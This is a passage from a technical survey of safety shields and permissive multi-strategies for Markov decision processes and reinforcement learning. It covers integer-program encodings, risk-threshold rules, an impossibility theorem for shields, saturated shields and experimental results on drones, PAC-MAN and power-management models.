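& x_s \le r(s,a) + \textstyle\sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\,x_t + (1-y_{s,a}) && \text{(controller states)},\\
& x_s \le r(s,a) + \textstyle\sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\,x_t && \text{(environment states)}.
\end{aligned}$$

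Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The binary variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the multi-strategy allows $a$ in $s$, and the second constraint requires at least one allowed action in each controller state. The variable $x_s$ is the expected reward the controller is guaranteed from $s$, whichever allowed actions it takes and whatever the environment does, so it cannot exceed the value of any allowed action.

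The term $(1-y_{s,a})$ disables the constraint for a disallowed action by adding 1 to the right-hand side. The program first rescales the rewards so that every value is below 1, so the added 1 guarantees that the constraint holds.

For an upper limit, such as the robot's 5 moves, the inequalities turn round. The constraint for going north could read

$$x_{\text{SW}} \ge 1 + 0.7\,x_{\text{NW}} + 0.3\,x_{\text{E}} - 100\,(1-y_{\text{north}}),$$

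where $x_{\text{E}}$ is the expected number of moves remaining once the robot has tried to go east. If $y_{\text{north}} = 1$ and the multi-strategy also allows going south at the start, the constraints together force $x_{\text{NW}}$ up to at least 15.17, which breaks the limit. With $y_{\text{north}} = 0$, the 100 makes the right-hand side negative and the constraint has no effect.

The last term of the objective, $-x_{\bar{s}}$, is meant to break ties in favour of the multi-strategy with the better guaranteed reward. The paper rescales the penalties to at least 1 and concludes that the tie-breaker can never outweigh them. This is true for whole-number penalties but not in general. If one multi-strategy has penalty 1 and guarantees 0.5, and another has penalty 1.1 and guarantees 0.9, the program selects the second despite its higher penalty. Scaling the penalties up to whole numbers avoids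 the problem.

Loops without reward need extra constraints. In the wait/go example, where going has a reward of 1, waiting adds only the constraint $x \le x$. A solution could therefore allow waiting and still set $x = 1$, although a controller that waits forever gets no reward. To exclude such solutions, the program assigns each state a rank. If a state has positive $x$ and an allowed action there has no reward, at least one possible next state must have a strictly lower rank.

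To see why this is enough, consider such an action. Either it can lead to a state with a larger $x$, or all its next states have the same $x$ as the current state and the named one has a lower rank. A play that always moves to such a state never returns to an earlier one, so it must reach an action that earns a reward. Every compliant strategy therefore has some chance of earning one. Since "wait" leads only back to its own state, which cannot rank below itself, the program has to disallow waiting or set $x$ to 0.

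Ranks are unnecessary when the requirement is an upper limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. The inequalities are reversed in this case, so any non-negative numbers that satisfy them are upper bounds on the true risks.

Dynamic penalties need a second set of value variables to track the expected penalty from each state. The optimal penalty can be infinite, as when a cart returns to the depot forever and collects a penalty on every visit because the narrow lane is closed each time. The method therefore first checks that a sound strategy exists. If one does but the integer program has no solution, every sound deterministic multi-strategy has an infinite penalty.

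Randomised multi-strategies cannot be encoded directly in a linear program, because the constraints would multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. Dräger and colleagues therefore restrict the probabilities to multiples of $1/M$ and add states to the game to simulate the random draw. They prove that two sets of allowed actions per state are always enough, which limits the number of added states. For $M = 10$, the game moves to one of four added states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the multi-strategy assigns each of these states to one of the two sets. Sums of these probabilities give every multiple of 0.1 up to 1, so the multi-strategy can choose a set with any of the permitted probabilities.

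The restriction raises the penalty only slightly if $M$ is large. Under static penalties, setting $M$ to the sum of all penalties divided by $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty within $\varepsilon$ of that of any sound multi-strategy. The robot has five actions with penalty 1, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires $M = 50$. With probabilities restricted to multiples of 1/50, the best multi-strategy allows north with probability 0.32 and has a penalty of 0.68.

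### Stopping the solver early

An integer programming solver finds better and better solutions, then has to prove that the last one is the best. A user who runs out of time can stop it and use the latest solution. That multi-strategy is still sound because every solution satisfies all the constraints, including the requirement, but its penalty may be higher than necessary. Plain value iteration does not guarantee soundness when stopped early.

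Proving optimality can take most of the solving time. Ujma found that the solver often produced a sound multi-strategy quickly, then spent a prohibitively long time trying to prove it optimal. Rounding errors are a separate concern. Of the two commercial solvers tested, CPLEX sometimes reported a suboptimal multi-strategy as optimal, while Gurobi did not. Solving the restricted MDP once more is a quick way to check that rounding has not also affected soundness.

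### Case studies

Dräger and colleagues built the method into PRISM-games, a tool for analysing stochastic games, and tested it on six kinds of model. The table gives the largest version of each. The times were measured on a 2.8 GHz computer, using Gurobi to solve for the multi-strategies.

| Model | States (controller's) | Requirement | Lowest penalty | Time for one strategy | Time for multi-strategy |
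|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud machines | 34,953 (8,705) | deployed on preferred machines with probability ≥ 0.999 | 0.01, dynamic | 0.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Choosing data sources for a stock price app | 23,137 (9,025) | expected response time ≤ 10,000 | 0.0013, static | 0.9 s | 47.6 s |
| Sharing a local power grid | 62,245 (9,173) | probability of breaking the protocol ≤ 0.1 | 52, static | 5.6 s | 19.4 s |
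| Investing in a hostile market | 21,593 (6,644) | expected profit ≥ 8.99 | 1, static | 2.2 s | 209 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 (13,793) | task done with probability ≥ 0.9999 | 0.89, dynamic | 0.8 s | 3.8 s |
| Collective decisions in a sensor network | 1,240 (604) | consensus with probability ≥ 0.9999 | 2, static | 0.05 s | 1.7 s |

Each model has its own weights, so penalties can be informative within a model but are not comparable between rows. The investor's penalty of 1 means that the multi-strategy disallows only one action in the whole game. After buying shares immediately, the investor can act freely and still make 90% of the highest expected profit. In the power grid, a selfish household gains by ignoring a rule that spreads out demand. Lowering the acceptable probability of its doing so from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the penalty from 52 to 186.

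Solving time depends on more than model size, as the largest model was among the quickest to solve. Yet doubling the number of states in the investor model raised the time for a multi-strategy from 12 to 209 seconds, and the time for a single strategy only from 0.9 to 2.2 seconds. Much of the solving time comes from the binary variables, one for each action in each controller state. Solving time also depends on the solver. CPLEX took 184 seconds for the team model and found no optimal solution for the larger investor model within five minutes.

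Randomised multi-strategies were much harder to compute. The extra states roughly tripled the size of most of the models, and the solver finished within five minutes only on the smallest, which had 49 states. The interrupted runs still gave sound results, and some were much more permissive. In the sensor network, the penalty fell from 2 to 0.38 with $M = 100$, but was 1.9 with $M = 200$ and 0.5 with $M = 300$. These two finer grids contain the grid for $M = 100$, so in theory they should do at least as well. The differences reflect how far the solver got before it was interrupted.

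Ujma also tried a multi-strategy in the running stock price app. The app had four data sources, with response times from 100 to 700 milliseconds, and every 30 seconds the source in use failed for ten seconds. When that happened, a controller with a single strategy picked another source at random, while the multi-strategy gave a suitable replacement. Sixty updates took 111 seconds with the single strategy and 88 with the multi-strategy. This was a single five-minute run, and picking at random is a weak alternative. A controller that fell back on the next-best action in the solved game would probably have removed much of the 23-second difference.

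### What a single score leaves out

With a limit of 5 moves, the robot example has a second solution with a static penalty of 1, which the paper does not mention. It disallows going south at the start and allows everything else. The robot then has to go east, which takes 5 moves on average, and never reaches the southwest. Being allowed to go north from there has no effect, so the robot has no real choice left, whereas the first solution lets it choose between two routes. Neither multi-strategy contains the other, and they have the same static penalty and the same guaranteed number of moves, so the tie-breaker doesn't help and the solver may return either.

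Dynamic penalties do separate the two. The first has a penalty of 2.5 and the second 4, because a robot that keeps failing to get east makes four moves at the start on average, with south disallowed each time. But both kinds of penalty can lead to odd choices. Suppose a harmless door leads to a room where safety requires disallowing ten actions, each action has a penalty of 1, and a run passes the door and the room at most once. Leaving the door open gives a total penalty of 10 under either kind. Closing it gives only 1, because the ten actions can stay allowed in a room that the controller never enters, so the optimal multi-strategy closes the door.

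If every action has a positive static penalty, allowing one more always lowers the total penalty, so the designer cannot add any action to an optimal deterministic multi-strategy without losing soundness. With dynamic penalties, an optimal multi-strategy may still leave room for more actions. For example, it may close the door and also disallow the ten actions, which adds no penalty if the controller never reaches them. The designer could then open the door without losing soundness.

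Zero penalties cause a similar loss. One way the paper speeds up the solver is by allowing at most one zero-penalty action in each state, since allowing more would not improve the score. The resulting multi-strategy is still optimal, but it may exclude harmless actions.

The designer can influence the result by choosing the penalties. For example, giving the robot's southward move at the start a penalty of 2 would rule out the second solution. Dräger and colleagues say that penalties should reflect the relative importance of actions, and that the totals serve to rank multi-strategies and need not mean anything on their own. But the designer then has to know in advance which options will matter, and one reason for wanting a multi-strategy is that nobody knows which action will become unavailable.

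Other methods do not optimise a global permissiveness score. Baier and colleagues judge permissiveness state by state. Their certificate is a set of numbers that must not rise in expectation. They call it most permissive in a state if no action there makes it rise, so the controller may take any action. Setting every number to 1 achieves this everywhere but guarantees nothing about safety, so here too there is a trade-off between permissiveness and the requirement. Heck and colleagues build memoryless pre-shields from behaviour that the user supplies. A later section covers the resulting saturated shields.

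## Shields that block each action above a risk threshold

In many systems every action carries some small risk, because a sensor can fail or a gust of wind can push a drone sideways. No zero-risk shield exists for these systems, as with the wide lane that had a one-in-a-million crash probability.

Even where zero-risk actions exist, there may be very few. Heck and colleagues tested a zero-risk shield in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained for reward alone.

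Könighofer and colleagues show that this caution can reduce an agent's reward, using a simulated delivery drone that the wind displaces with probability 5%. With a zero-risk shield, the drone learned to take a long way round a building. With shields that allowed a risk of up to 3% or 5% within the next 20 steps, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. Agents with either of these shields learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or with the zero-risk one. Shields with lower risk limits had fewer crashes during training.

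### Four rules for setting the limit

A threshold shield compares the risk of each action with a limit. The limit can be set in several ways, which can give very different results.

| Rule | Allow action $a$ in state $s$ if |
|---|---|
| Absolute | $r(s,a) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Relative to the best safety value | $1-r(s,a) \ge \lambda\,(1-r(s))$ |
| Relative to the best risk | $\kappa\, r(s,a) \le r(s)$ |
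| Additive | $r(s,a) \le r(s) + m$ |

The absolute rule uses the same limit in every state. Könighofer and colleagues use it for the drone, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses it too. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the shield-building tool of that name, expresses the same rule in safety values. The shield blocks every action with a safety value below $\gamma$, which amounts to a risk limit of $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$.

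The same paper defines the second rule, which blocks an action if its safety value is below $\lambda$ times the best one in the state. Written in terms of risk, it allows an action if

$$r(s,a) \le r(s) + (1-\lambda)(1-r(s)).$$

The third rule comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. They call the factor $\delta$ instead of $\kappa$, so the result is known as a $\delta$-shield. With $\kappa = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. They argue against absolute limits because in some states every action is risky, and a shield should still favour the safer ones.

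Heck and colleagues compare the third rule with an additive variant, which adds a fixed margin to the best risk. Their shields limit the average risk of the agent's random choice, rather than the risk of each action. With a margin of 0.05, the cart at the depot could take the narrow lane with probability one half, since the average risk would be 0.05, but not with certainty.

The next table gives the highest action risk that each rule allows, for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.95$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $m = 0.05$.

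| Best risk in the state | Absolute | Relative, safety value | Relative, risk | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0595 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | no action passes | 0.145 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | no action passes | 0.525 | 1 | 0.55 |

With these settings, the risk-based relative rule is stricter than the one based on safety values when the best risk is below about 0.048, and more lenient when it is above that. When the best risk is 0, the risk-based rule allows no risk, because any multiple of 0 is 0, while the rule based on safety values allows a risk of 0.05. When the best risk is 0.5, the risk-based rule allows even an action that is certain to end in a crash, while the other rule allows only slightly more than the minimum risk.

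When the best risk is 0, lowering $\kappa$ does not help, because any positive value still blocks an action with a risk of one in a million, while $\kappa = 0$ blocks nothing. Heck and colleagues found the same in their experiments, where all models had a starting risk of 0 and the risk-based shield allowed no risky choices for any factor they could have picked.

### How far ahead the shield looks

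In practice, threshold shields usually count only failures within the next $h$ steps. The action risk then becomes

$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\, r_{h-1}(s'),$$

where $\delta(s,a)(s')$ is again the transition probability and $r_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest risk achievable in the remaining $h-1$ steps.

One reason for a finite look-ahead is that failure often becomes certain over an unlimited time. Jansen and colleagues add that their model of the environment comes from observations, so its errors accumulate over longer horizons, and that a short horizon leaves fewer states to analyse. Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon to match the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

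Computing time also limits how far ahead a shield can look. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, calculated risks during a two-player game of Snake. The snake chooses a direction only at corners and crossings, so the program could analyse the next decision while the snake was moving towards it. Computing time grew exponentially with the horizon, the number of turns the program looked ahead. Horizons of up to 17 always took less than a second, while a horizon of 20 took up to about three seconds and one near 30 took more than ten seconds on average. A horizon of 15 was enough for this game. The shielded agent won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for the unshielded one, and never lost through a collision during training.

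A shield with a finite look-ahead can miss dangers beyond that range. Suppose a cart reaches the entrance of a one-way lane that leads to a cliff 15 steps away. A shield that looks 10 steps ahead computes a risk of 0 at the entrance and lets the cart in. By the time the cliff comes within range, the cart can no longer turn back.

### When no action passes

The relative and additive rules always allow at least the safest action, but an absolute limit may block every action. On the hilltop, for example, the lowest action risk is 0.02, so a limit of 0.01 blocks them all.

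Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and their shield allows only the least risky actions there, here the ramp and the detour, which in effect applies the value-preserving rule. Könighofer and colleagues also mention a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing. Either way, the limit no longer holds in that state.

An agent can reach a dangerous state even if the shield allowed every earlier action. For example, a shield with a risk limit of 0.05 allows a detour because its average risk is 0.02. But one time in five the detour leads to an icy bridge, where the risk is 0.1 and the shield blocks every action.

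### How small risks add up

Suppose the shield at the depot has an absolute limit of 0.1. The narrow lane has an action risk of exactly 0.1, so the shield allows it on every trip. If the cart always takes it and the environment always pushes, the probability of a crash within $n$ trips is

$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

This is 52% after 7 trips and 90% after 22. The shield has applied its rule correctly each time, but the action risk is calculated as if the cart will play as safely as possible afterwards, which it never does.

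Könighofer and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which the probability of failure over four steps must be at most 0.1 and a tempting action carries a risk of 0.1 each time. An agent can take the action once and still meet the requirement, but taking it four times gives a failure probability of 0.34. They consider three options: always allow the action, allow it only if the agent has not taken it before, or never allow it.

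They choose the first option, although they acknowledge that the run may then break the requirement. In other models, never allowing the action would leave the agent with no actions. Allowing it once would restrict the agent because of a risk it has already survived. That objection to allowing it once is reasonable if the aim is to limit danger from now on, since a cart that has come through the narrow lane unharmed is as safe at the depot as one that never entered it. But if the requirement covers the whole run, earlier risks count too, because they have used up part of the permitted probability.

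Some threshold rules do give a bound, although it weakens with every choice. Take the rule based on safety values, with risks computed without a finite look-ahead. Each action it allows keeps the expected safety value at no less than $\lambda$ times its current value, and the environment cannot push the expectation any lower. A failed play has safety value 0 and no play has a value above 1, so

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the first } N \text{ choices}) \ge \lambda^N (1-r(s_0)).$$

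For the cart with $\lambda = 0.9$, the bound is $0.9^N$, which equals the probability of staying safe if the cart always takes the narrow lane and the environment always pushes. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a starting risk of 0, the bound falls below one half after 14 choices. To guarantee 95% safety over 1,000 choices, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.99995. The shield would then block even a single trip through the narrow lane, although one trip might be acceptable.

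Under the risk-based rule with $\kappa = 0.5$, each choice can double the expected risk. A starting risk of 0 stays at 0, but if the starting risk is 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 after seven choices and is useless.

Heck and colleagues prove that no setting of the risk-based rule works for every model. For any factor and any safety threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the shield allows a series of choices that no strategy meeting the threshold could have made. The shield can also be too strict and block a choice even though the run would have met the threshold whatever the agent did next.

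Jansen and colleagues consider a more cautious local rule, which assumes the worst possible choices after the current action instead of the best. This would limit the risk whatever the agent did later, but it could leave states without any allowed action. For the cart, even a trip through the wide lane would have a risk of 1, because the rule assumes the cart will always take the narrow lane afterward. To allow the narrow lane once but not every time, a shield has to consider what has already happened, as shields that bound the whole run do.

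### The experiments with PAC-MAN and a warehouse

In 2020, Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first counted how often each ghost moved in each direction in small mazes, given the player's rough position. They used these counts to set the probabilities of the ghosts' moves in larger mazes, so the model was an MDP that treated those moves as random.

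The shield's model left out the dots, which do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. In one maze this cut the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to about $10^{12}$. The shield looked ten steps ahead, and computing it for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. If the learner stopped making progress, the shield temporarily relaxed its factor to allow more actions.

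The player gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for winning, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
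| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the player rarely or never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step look-ahead was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

Another simplification may have contributed. To save time, they computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the risks were independent. Each calculation assumes that the player only has to escape from one ghost. If two ghosts approach from opposite ends of a corridor, the player could escape from either one alone by running towards the other. Both risks may then be 0, which makes the combined risk 0 even though the player is trapped.

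In the second experiment, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The share of successful runs rose from 16% with no shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

These improvements are large, but the baseline was weak. The learner used a simple method with three to five hand-picked features, and without a shield it won only 4% of games even in the smallest maze. The shield also used information about the ghosts' behavior that the unshielded learner lacked. Win rates also don't show whether the shield would keep the probability of failure below a particular level.

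### Measurements against a permitted level

In 2026, Heck and colleagues measured whether shielded agents stayed within a permitted level of risk. They used four models with three agents each: a greedy one trained only for reward, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They tested each combination of model and agent at three permitted levels of risk. With the additive threshold shield, the agent exceeded the permitted level in 12 of the 36 cases.

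The shield failed most clearly in a power-management model, where a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The greedy agent failed with probability 0.479 both with and without the shield, while the permitted levels were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The shield blocked none of the agent's choices, so each choice must have stayed within the margin, and the high failure probability came from many small risks.

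In a drone model, the same kind of shield reduced the random agent's failure probability from 0.962 to 0.052 while allowing 84% of its choices. That probability is still slightly above the permitted level of 0.05 and five times the level of 0.01. In the corridor, the shield was as strict as a zero-risk shield for the greedy agent at the two lower levels. Heck and colleagues observe that in many models the additive shield either acts like a zero-risk shield or has no effect.

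### Why people use them anyway

Threshold shields are much easier to compute than the multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues, which require solving an NP-hard problem. Standard solvers can compute the action risks, and they can process many states in parallel because each state's limit does not depend on what the shield allows in other states. In the tests by Heck and colleagues, this computation took less than a second.

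At run time, the shield needs only the current state and a table of risks. In the same tests, on models with up to about 87,000 states, the additive shield handled between 2,200 and 3,000 queries per second, including simulation time, and needed at most about 14 MB of extra memory. A user can change the threshold during a run without solving the model again.

A threshold shield always allows the safest actions, so even after taking several risks, the agent can play as safely from then on as it could without the shield. When a task involves only a few risky decisions, even the worst case may be acceptable. For instance, with $\lambda = 0.99$, a starting risk of 0 and ten decisions, the agent stays safe with a probability of at least 90%.

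## Shields that bound the total probability of failure

A threshold shield can let many small risks add up, so a shield meant to keep the failure probability of a whole run below a safety threshold must also account for earlier risks. Heck and colleagues study how much such a shield can guarantee in an MDP, starting from two properties that Alshiekh and colleagues wanted a shield to have. A shield is safe if every strategy meets the threshold once shielded, and fully permissive if it never changes a strategy that already meets the threshold.

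For a threshold of 0, the zero-risk shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both, even if the shield uses the whole history.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a cart reaches either an east or a west crossing, each with probability 0.5. At either crossing it can brake, which is safe, or drive on, which always ends in a crash. The safety threshold is 0.5.

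| Choice at the east crossing | Choice at the west crossing | Failure probability | Meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | brake | 0 | yes |
| drive on | brake | 0.5 | yes |
| brake | drive on | 0.5 | yes |
| drive on | drive on | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is both safe and fully permissive. If an agent drives on at both crossings, the shield must change the agent's choice at at least one of them, say the east one. A second agent drives on at the east crossing but brakes at the west one. If it arrives at the east crossing, the shield has the same history and intended choice as before, so it makes the same change. But the second agent meets the threshold, so a fully permissive shield would not change its choices. The same argument applies if the shield intervenes at the west crossing.

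An extra chance move at the start extends the proof to other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.1, the cart reaches the crossings with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes safely. For 0.9, it crashes immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise reaches the crossings. In both cases, the total crash probability is within the threshold exactly when the cart, having reached the crossings, crashes there with probability at most 0.5.

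A formula for the failure probability shows where the difficulty lies. Write $r(s,d)$ for the average action risk of a random choice $d$ in state $s$. For any strategy in an MDP,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = r(s_0) + \sum_{h} p(h)\,\big[r(s_h,d_h) - r(s_h)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all possible histories $h$, $p(h)$ is the probability that a run begins with $h$, $s_h$ is the state it has reached, and $d_h$ is the strategy's choice there. Each bracket is the extra risk of a choice compared with the safest action. To derive the formula, follow the expected state risk, which starts at $r(s_0)$ and rises at each step by the average extra risk. After $n$ steps it lies between the probability of having failed already and the probability of ever failing, so in the limit it equals the failure probability.

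During a run, a shield can add up only the terms on the path taken so far, because the terms on other branches depend on what the agent would have done there.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues describe two ways of filling this gap. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have played as safely as possible on all other branches. With $p_k$ for the probability of the first $k$ steps of the current run, it allows the choice $d_n$ if

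$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} p_k\,\big[r(s_k,d_k) - r(s_k)\big] \le \nu - r(s_0),$$

where $\nu$ is the safety threshold. Otherwise it restricts the agent to value-preserving actions, which add no extra risk.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous play on all other branches. Let $\bar r(s)$ be the highest failure probability that any strategy has from $s$, and define $\bar r(s,d)$ accordingly. The shield adds up the risk that the agent has avoided, and allows $d_n$ if

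$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} p_k\,\big[\bar r(s_k) - \bar r(s_k,d_k)\big] \ge \bar r(s_0) - \nu.$$

One of the paper's examples amounts to a cart that makes three trips. On each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless wide lane or a narrow lane with a crash probability of 0.1. On the third, it has to take the narrow lane. The total failure probability can range from 0.1 to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. The threshold is 0.2, and the agent proposes choosing its first lane by a fair coin toss.

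The coin toss adds a risk of $0.5 \times (0.19 - 0.1) = 0.045$. The optimistic shield allows it because up to 0.1 of extra risk is acceptable. The pessimistic shield requires the agent to avoid a risk of 0.071, but the coin toss avoids only $0.5 \times (0.271 - 0.19) = 0.0405$, so the shield sends the cart down the wide lane, which avoids enough risk (0.081). On the second trip the cart may take either lane, because even two narrow trips carry a total risk of only 0.19.

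The optimistic shield is fully permissive. A single run contains only some of the terms in the formula for the failure probability, and no term is negative, so a strategy that meets the threshold never exceeds the limit. The shield's safety guarantee is weak because it ensures only that the choices made so far on the current path could have come from a strategy that meets the threshold. At each crossing, driving on has a weighted extra risk of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it at both and the cart crashes with probability 1.

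The pessimistic shield is safe, but it may change strategies that meet the threshold, because it intervenes whenever the choices so far could also have come from a strategy that does not meet it. At the crossings, it allows only braking.

The weights $p_k$ make the optimistic shield especially lenient towards agents that randomise, because the agent's random choices also reduce the probability of the path. If an agent picks uniformly among four actions, $p_k$ falls below 0.001 within five steps, and after that even a fatal choice has almost no weight. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, the optimistic shield blocked almost none of a random agent's choices. In one model that agent failed with probability 0.73, although the thresholds were between 0.05 and 0.2.

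### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield gives up more than it needs to. At the crossings, a shield could safely allow driving on in the east as long as it forbids it in the west. More generally, for any number $q$ between 0 and 1, it could allow the cart to drive on with probability at most $q$ at the east crossing and at most $1-q$ at the west one. The worst case is then

$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q) = 0.5.$$

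Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe and no safe shield allows all the same strategies plus at least one more. Every value of $q$ gives a saturated shield, and none of these shields is more permissive than another. Choosing between them means deciding which branch should get the permitted risk.

A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that the MDP's safest strategy can meet. The proof takes any sequence of increasingly permissive safe shields and combines them into one that allows whatever any of them allows. If the combined shield allowed a strategy whose failure probability exceeded the threshold, that strategy would exceed it within finitely many steps. Those steps involve only finitely many choices, so one shield in the sequence would already allow them all and could not be safe. The combined shield is therefore safe, and Zorn's lemma then gives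 a safe shield that no other safe shield exceeds in permissiveness. The proof does not show how to compute one.

The optimistic shield allows exactly what can be put together from the choices that saturated shields allow. Every saturated shield allows everything that the pessimistic shield allows. Heck and colleagues conjecture the converse, that the pessimistic shield allows anything that every saturated shield allows.

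### Building a shield from recorded behaviour

Since some choice between branches is unavoidable, Heck and colleagues let the agent's own behaviour decide it. Their offline construction starts with a shield that allows only value-preserving actions and goes through a log of the agent's past runs. Each entry consists of a history and the choice the agent wanted to make there. The algorithm tentatively allows this choice, along with the earlier choices that lead to it, and computes the worst failure probability that the enlarged shield would permit:

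$$V(h) = \max\Big\{ r(s_h),\ \max_{d\ \text{allowed at}\ h}\ \sum_a d(a) \sum_{s'} \delta(s_h,a)(s')\, V(h\,d\,a\,s') \Big\}.$$

Here $h\,d\,a\,s'$ is the history extended by the choice, the action drawn and the next state. The log is finite, so the recursion eventually reaches histories with no recorded choices, where $V(h)$ is the state risk. The algorithm keeps the new entry if the value at the start is at most $\nu$ and discards it otherwise.

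The first entry in a log might be driving on at the east crossing, which the algorithm keeps because allowing it gives a worst case of 0.5. Driving on at the west crossing would then raise the worst case to 1, so the algorithm rejects it. If the entries came in the opposite order, the cart could drive on in the west but not in the east. A useless risk early in the log can therefore cause the algorithm to reject a useful one later, so Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log first.

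The finished shield treats every entry in the log exactly as some saturated shield would, but it may be too strict about behaviour outside the log. The algorithm can also allow any random mixture of the choices it allows at a history, because a mixture's failure probability cannot exceed that of its worst component.

The online construction needs no log. It also starts with only value-preserving actions. It records what the agent tries to do during each episode, then adds the safe choices after the episode ends. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent tries it, but may allow it from the next episode onwards.

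Updating the shield at every step is unsafe, although it would spare the agent from waiting. Suppose the cart always tries to drive on. If it reaches the east crossing, the updated shield allows it to drive on there, with a worst-case crash probability of 0.5. If it reaches the west crossing, the updated shield allows it to drive on there instead, with the same worst case. Each shield is safe on its own, but the cart crashes with probability 1 because the shield that applies depends on which crossing it happens to reach. Updating between episodes avoids this problem because the shield is fixed before the crossing is randomly determined.

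A third variant is memoryless, meaning that it decides by the current state alone. It needs less data because it allows the same choices after every history that ends in the same state. But like a memoryless multi-strategy, it cannot allow a cart to take a risky lane a limited number of times and then forbid it.

### Measured permissiveness and cost

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in the experiments from the previous section. They built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour. The table shows the results for the greedy agents at a threshold of 0.2. The last four columns give the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed.

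| Model | States | Failure without shield | Zero-risk | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 73.5% |
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 87.0% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Drone, small | 1,859 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 53.8% | 65.6% | 23.9% |
| Drone, large | about 87,000 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 16.0% |

For the small drone, the zero-risk shield allowed 20.7% of the choices, the online shield 53.8% and the offline shield 65.6%. With the offline shield, the drone failed with probability 0.200, the full permitted risk. The gains were much smaller at stricter thresholds. At a threshold of 0.01, the offline shield allowed 21.8% of the drone's choices, only about one percentage point more than the zero-risk shield. The pessimistic shield was no real improvement on the zero-risk shield in any of the 36 cases.

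The constructed shields do less well when an agent rarely repeats itself. A small drone that acts at random almost never produces the same long history twice. This probably explains why the offline shield allowed no more of the drone's choices than the zero-risk shield did, even at a threshold of 0.2. The memoryless shield, which can reuse what it has learned about a state, raised the share of choices allowed from 72% to 81%, still slightly less than the additive threshold shield allowed.

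Some interventions were unnecessary. In the power-management model, the random agent fails with probability 0.131 without a shield, so it needs none at a threshold of 0.2. The offline shield still blocked 16% of its choices, while the memoryless shield blocked none.

The failure probabilities for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while those for the other shields come from exact calculations, so the two are not always comparable. For the greedy agent in the power-management model, the optimistic shield blocked almost nothing, yet its measured failure probability was about 0.165, compared with 0.479 without a shield. This is probably because many failures come after step 50. Heck and colleagues prove that the online shield is safe, so its safety does not depend on these measurements.

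The extra permissiveness requires more time and memory. For each query, the online and offline shields must solve a small linear program to check whether the agent's intended choice is a mixture of allowed ones. With greedy agents at a threshold of 0.2, the online shield processed between 700 and 1,800 queries per second and the offline shield between 1,600 and 2,300, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the zero-risk shield. The constructed shields also store histories, which took between 40 and 430 MB, while the zero-risk shield used at most about 11 MB. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer. For the small drone, it processed 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes.

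### Violation budgets

Another approach requires more information from the agent. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds to each state of a known MDP a number that limits the probability of failure from that point on. A follow-up, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), calls this number the violation budget. The initial budget is the safety threshold. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and declares the budget for each possible next state.

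With $b$ for the current budget and $b'(s')$ for the declared budget in state $s'$, the shield accepts a choice $d$ if

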